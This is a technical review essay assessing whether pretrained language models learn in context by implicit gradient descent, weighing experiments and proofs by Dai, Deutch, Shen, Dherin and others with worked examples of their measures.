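Language models are trained on ordinary text, not regression prompts, so the claim that they too learn in context by gradient descent needs separate evidence. In a comment on *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, an Alignment Forum post about his work, von Oswald wrote that he makes the claim only for the simple problems his group studied and that he was looking for a way to test it in pretrained models.

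The transfer claim has two versions, which differ in the weights that gradient descent is supposed to change. In the regression constructions, the transformer fits a separate linear model with a few dozen weights at most. In the stronger version, a prompt acts on the language model as if someone had fine-tuned it on the examples. Gilad Deutch and colleagues point out in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* that researchers call both "gradient descent", although the calculations are very different. The gradient for a linear model is a sum of errors times inputs, while the gradient for a language model has to be computed back through all its layers for billions of weights.

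### Prompts as implicit fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued for the stronger version. They start from an identity for a linear layer with weights $W_0$. Training it on inputs $x_i$ adds a sum of products $e_i x_i^\top$ to the weights, where $e_i$ is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, times the step size. For a new input $x$, the trained layer gives

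$$\Big(W_0+\sum_i e_i x_i^\top\Big)x = W_0x+\sum_i (x_i\cdot x)\,e_i .$$

The last sum has the form of linear attention, with the $x_i$ as keys and the $e_i$ as values. Dai and colleagues use the identity in reverse, to rewrite attention as a weight update. Without the softmax, attention to the example tokens adds $\sum_i (k_i\cdot q)\,v_i$ to the output, which has the same effect as adding $\sum_i v_ik_i^\top$ to a weight matrix that multiplies $q$. They call the values $v_i$ "meta-gradients".

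The reverse reading leaves out the loss. In the trained layer, $e_i$ depends on the error in the output for example $i$, whereas in attention, $v_i$ is whatever the value matrix produces, even if the matrix is random. Blaine objected to this gap.

The claim therefore rests on their experiments. They used two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and six datasets of short texts to classify, for example by sentiment or news topic. Each model either received up to 32 examples in its prompt or was fine-tuned on the same examples. To make the comparison close, they fine-tuned only the key and value matrices and went through the examples once, in the order of the prompt. The table gives averages over the six datasets.

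| Comparison of prompting with fine-tuning | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the answers corrected by fine-tuning that the prompt also corrected | 86% | 89% |
| Cosine between the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 |
| Cosine between attention scores within the question, before → after fine-tuning | 0.338 → 0.442 | 0.355 → 0.434 |
| Rank correlation of attention to the examples | 0.193 | 0.214 |

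Random changes and random attention weights scored about zero on the second and fourth measures.

The first measure covers only questions that fine-tuning corrected, so a model that answered everything correctly would score 100% on it, however it worked. Prompting was much more accurate than fine-tuning. On the sentiment dataset SST-2, the smaller model was right 70.5% of the time without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with the prompt. The prompt corrected 91.8% of the answers that fine-tuning had corrected, which is about what its overall accuracy would suggest. Across all six datasets, this share was ten points higher than the prompt's average accuracy. The gap could mean that prompting and fine-tuning work in the same way, or only that both correct the easier questions.

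Dai and colleagues also used their theory to modify attention, adding a running average of past values because gradient descent with momentum averages past gradients. In a model with 350 million parameters, this raised average accuracy on six in-context tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. However, the change also gives more weight to recent tokens, which they note was already known to help language models, so it could have helped even if values don't act as gradients.

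### Corrected measures and untrained networks

Deutch and colleagues found a flaw in the second measure. Dai and colleagues had scaled every attention output to length one before subtracting the output without examples. Suppose the output without examples is $(1,0,0)$, the prompt adds $(0,\sqrt3,0)$ and fine-tuning adds $(0,0,\sqrt3)$. The two changes are perpendicular, so their cosine should be zero. Scaling the new outputs to length one gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2},0)$ and $(\tfrac12,0,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. Subtracting $(1,0,0)$ leaves both with a first entry of $-\tfrac12$, so their cosine is 0.25.

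Two unrelated changes of this size would therefore score higher than either GPT model did. When Deutch and colleagues repeated the measurement on the smaller model without the scaling, the average cosine fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

They also corrected the third measure, which had compared the attention scores themselves, so that it compares only how the examples change those scores. Most of a score's value is present before any examples are added, so a high cosine between the scores may depend little on what the examples changed.

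Their most useful addition was a baseline of untrained networks. A network with random weights hasn't learned to learn from examples, so any similarity between prompting and fine-tuning there must have another source, perhaps that both procedures apply the same matrices to the same example tokens. The table averages their results over five datasets.

| Network | Changes in attention output | Changes in attention scores |
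|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Random weights | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Random weights, but trained embeddings and layer normalisation | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Pretraining makes no difference on attention outputs. On attention scores, the pretrained network has a higher average, mainly because of one dataset, SST5, where it scored 0.31 and the untrained network 0.05. Deutch and colleagues call the untrained baseline strong evidence against the claim that prompting mimics fine-tuning. I wouldn't go that far, because a measure that can't separate trained from untrained networks can neither support nor refute the claim.

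The same paper adds an objection in principle. In a forward pass, a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. In fine-tuning, the change to a layer's weights also depends on all the later layers, because the gradient comes back from the output. A single pass therefore can't easily imitate fine-tuning of the network that is running it. (Abhishek Panigrahi and colleagues showed in 2023 that a transformer can simulate the training of a smaller transformer, but Deutch and colleagues know of no sign that real models do this.)

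Deutch and colleagues then tried a version of fine-tuning without this problem. It turns each layer's output directly into a guess at the next word and updates the layer using only the error of that guess. The similarity to prompting rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for attention scores. Both are still low, and they caution that the gain may come from side effects such as larger updates.

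### Sparse weights and reordered examples

Shen and colleagues argue against the transfer claim. The hypothesis about pretrained models, as they state it, covers any pretrained weights and any well-defined task. They object that experiments on networks trained with regression prompts offer little support for it, because such networks learn to expect a sequence of pairs followed by a query. They also concede that the hypothesis may be too strong, since one model doing something else on one task would refute it. A narrower claim, such as one about some tasks and some models, would survive many of their tests.

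Shen and colleagues argue partly by comparing the weights of LLaMA-7B with those in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, where almost all entries of the key and query matrices are zero. Scaled up to LLaMA-7B, whose token vectors have 4,096 entries, Shen and colleagues' version of these matrices would have 8,192 rows and columns and only 4,096 ones, so more than 99.99% of the entries would be zero. About 75% of the value matrix would also be zero. In LLaMA-7B itself, they found that a much smaller share of the weights fell below a small threshold.

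But the number of zeros depends on the coordinates in which a network stores its activations. For one-dimensional inputs, the construction's key and query matrix is the first one below. If every token is rotated by 45 degrees, and the keys and queries are too, the second matrix does the same job:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1/2&1/2\\1/2&1/2\end{pmatrix}.$$

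Rotations leave dot products unchanged, so both versions give the same attention scores, although the second has no zeros. Rotating only the tokens would reduce the share of zeros in the large matrices from 99.99% to about 50%. Rank would be a better quantity to compare, because rotations don't affect it. The calculation also assumes that the regression fills the whole token, but the construction needs only $d+1$ entries for inputs with $d$ dimensions, and a language model could use the rest for other things.

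Shen and colleagues also tracked GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, between training steps 310,000 and 380,000. Its weights kept changing, but its in-context accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that a proof for one choice of weights can't explain the ability. That is true, but a family of weights implements the same gradient step, and weights can change without leaving such a family. Their objection about the step size, which the construction ties to the number of examples, is also weaker for softmax attention.

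A better argument uses the order of the examples. If prompting a model with examples is equivalent to running an algorithm on them, reordering the examples must affect both in the same way. Full-batch gradient descent averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples from the news dataset AGNews in ten different orders. The model's next-word probabilities varied much more across these orders than they did after fine-tuning on the same examples with full-batch gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which uses a few examples at a time) or Adam. Results were similar for GPT-J and Qwen-7B.

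This is good evidence against exact full-batch gradient descent in these models. It is weaker evidence against methods that process the examples one by one, such as Akyürek and colleagues' construction. Deutch and colleagues make this point in reply, and note that Dai and colleagues had fine-tuned sequentially.

On the three-pair prompt, one online pass ends at the weights $(2,-1)$ if $(1,1)$ comes last, so the prediction for $(1,2)$ is 0. If $(1,1)$ comes second, the pass ends at $(1.5,-1)$ and the prediction is −1/2. After a second pass, both orders give $(2,-1)$.

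Shen and colleagues tested SGD and Adam, but they trained for 200 passes and measured every 20, and much of the effect of order may have disappeared by then. They report that the sensitivity fell as training went on. A prompt presents each example once, so the fair comparison is with a single pass. A sequential method would still have to reproduce the size and direction of the changes that reordering causes, which is a harder test than being sensitive to order.

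### Fine-tuning on the same examples

The most direct test of the stronger version is to fine-tune a model on the examples and compare its answers with the prompted model's. Shen and colleagues did this with LLaMA-7B on four classification datasets, using one, two, four or eight examples. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of one layer in the middle or near the top.

Prompting was usually more accurate than fine-tuning and improved faster with more examples. With eight examples, fine-tuning the whole model was 42% accurate on AGNews and 49% on SST-2. With 512 examples, these accuracies rose to 69% and 75%, which Shen and colleagues describe as comparable to prompting with far fewer examples. The gap between the two methods was similar in models of 1.5 and seven billion parameters.

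They also compared the ten most probable next words. Prompted and fine-tuned models shared fewer of these than two prompts with the same examples in different orders. But when they compared models fine-tuned with different learning rates and numbers of passes, most pairs also had little overlap. Low overlap between prompting and fine-tuning therefore isn't specific evidence against gradient descent. The difference in accuracy is stronger evidence.

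Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025), in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, found a similar difference when the context was a passage of text. They tested Llama 3.2 1B on questions from the SQuAD dataset. With the passage before the question in the prompt, the model answered 87.7% correctly. After one gradient step on the passage, which was then left out of the prompt, it answered 47.3% correctly.

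They then trained the model's starting weights so that a single gradient step would have the same effect as a prompt. This raised the second figure to 58.6%, or 72.0% when they restricted the step to a low-rank change of the weights. Even this training closed only part of the gap, which would not have existed if ordinary pretraining had already made a gradient step equivalent to a prompt.

These results are evidence against the stronger version of the transfer claim, but hardly any evidence against the weaker one, in which the language model fits a small internal model to the examples. Shen and colleagues tried to test the weaker version by fine-tuning single value matrices, but they had to guess where the internal model might be, and they acknowledge that they couldn't search all the possibilities. They also fine-tuned to reduce next-word prediction error, whereas an internal model might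 be fitted to some other loss.

### Any context as a change of weights

A more recent result seems to restore the link between prompts and training. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove that a context has exactly the same effect on a transformer block as some change to the block's feed-forward weights. This is exact for softmax attention too, and it holds for real prompts.

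In the simplest version, without residual connections, attention produces a vector and the feed-forward stage multiplies it by a matrix $W$. Let $a$ be the vector for the query alone and $a_C$ the vector for the query with its context. The changed weights have to turn $a$ into what $W$ would have made of $a_C$, and the smallest change that does so is

$$\Delta W=\frac{W(a_C-a)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}.$$

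For example, suppose $a=(2,0)$ and $a_C=(2,4)$, and

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

With the context, the block computes $Wa_C=(6,4)$. Without the context, the changed weights also give $(W+\Delta W)\,a=(6,4)$, so all later computation is the same.

The change depends on the query as well as the context. If another query gives $a=(0,1)$, the block with the $\Delta W$ above answers as if it had received no context, so that query needs a different $\Delta W$. Fine-tuning produces one set of weights for every query. Dai and colleagues' $\sum_i v_ik_i^\top$ is closer to fine-tuning because it's the same for all queries, but that is only because they removed the softmax.

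Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result in December 2025 to every token, every block, and blocks with residual connections and layer normalisation. Besides $\Delta W$, this requires a change to the constant that the feed-forward stage adds at the end. Their general formula is

$$\Delta W_i=\frac{W(g_i-f)f^\top}{\|f\|^2},$$

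where $g_i$ is the vector that reaches the feed-forward stage at position $i$ with the context, and $f$ is the one for the query alone. The formula works for any two vectors, provided that $f$ isn't zero. It can even turn the query's output into the output at an earlier position, which belongs to a different token.

Innocenti and Achour checked their theorem on five-layer transformers trained on two-dimensional regression, and the original and rewritten networks made closely matching predictions. Because the equality is algebraic, the match confirms the derivation and the code, but it would have held equally well if the networks had learned nothing.

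Dherin and colleagues then write the changes as gradient descent, with one step for each token of the context. This can be done for any sequence of changes, including those in a share price. Take the numbers 5, 7 and 3. With a step size of 1, gradient descent on the loss $-2w$ goes from 5 to 7, and a step on the loss $4w$ then goes from 7 to 3. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient form follows algebraically from adding up changes and holds for any weights, including those of an untrained network. They consider the gradient interesting because it contains the effect of each added token on the attention output.

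They choose the weights to get gradient descent on a recognisable objective. With linear attention and matrices much like von Oswald and colleagues', the change of weights becomes one full-batch gradient descent step on the squared error of the examples. They call this an existence proof. They also report that in networks trained on regression, the implicit weight changes closely follow those of actual fine-tuning. This finding is about particular trained networks, and it needed an experiment because it doesn't follow from the theorem.

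For a language model, the rewriting doesn't settle whether the change of weights is a gradient step. A change is a gradient step only relative to some loss, and that loss has to be fixed before looking at the change, because for any change one can find a loss that makes it a gradient step.

### Regression prompts for language models

One way to fix the loss is to give a language model the regression task itself. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng, 2026), a student project, describes such a test for TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters. The prompts contain random linear functions, and the plan is to compare the model's average squared error with that of one gradient step from zero and that of GD++, the variant that also shrinks the inputs. Sine curves are used as a further test outside the linear case.

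The paper reports no result of this test. Its experiments with pretrained models tested GPT-4o mini and a small Gemini 2.0 model on a classification task, with the input numbers written out as text. The models often classified new points correctly but were less reliable at recovering an example's label when the researchers hid it. Chandrupatla and colleagues didn't compare these answers with those from gradient descent, and users can't inspect either model's weights or activations.

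Even a completed TinyLlama test of this design would provide little evidence about the algorithm, because it compares only average errors. If the right answer is 10, predictions of 9 and 11 have the same squared error. The researchers would have to compare predictions prompt by prompt, and include ridge regression, least squares and sequential gradient descent among the candidates.

A number such as −0.5312 usually takes up several tokens in text, so a language model, unlike the regression networks, has to assemble each input before it can multiply anything by it. A poor match with gradient descent might come from misreading the numbers rather than from using a different algorithm. Using small whole numbers in the prompts and checking that the model can copy and multiply them would help separate the two explanations. Because TinyLlama's weights are public, researchers could also look for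 the residuals in its activations and swap them, as they could in a network trained only on regression.
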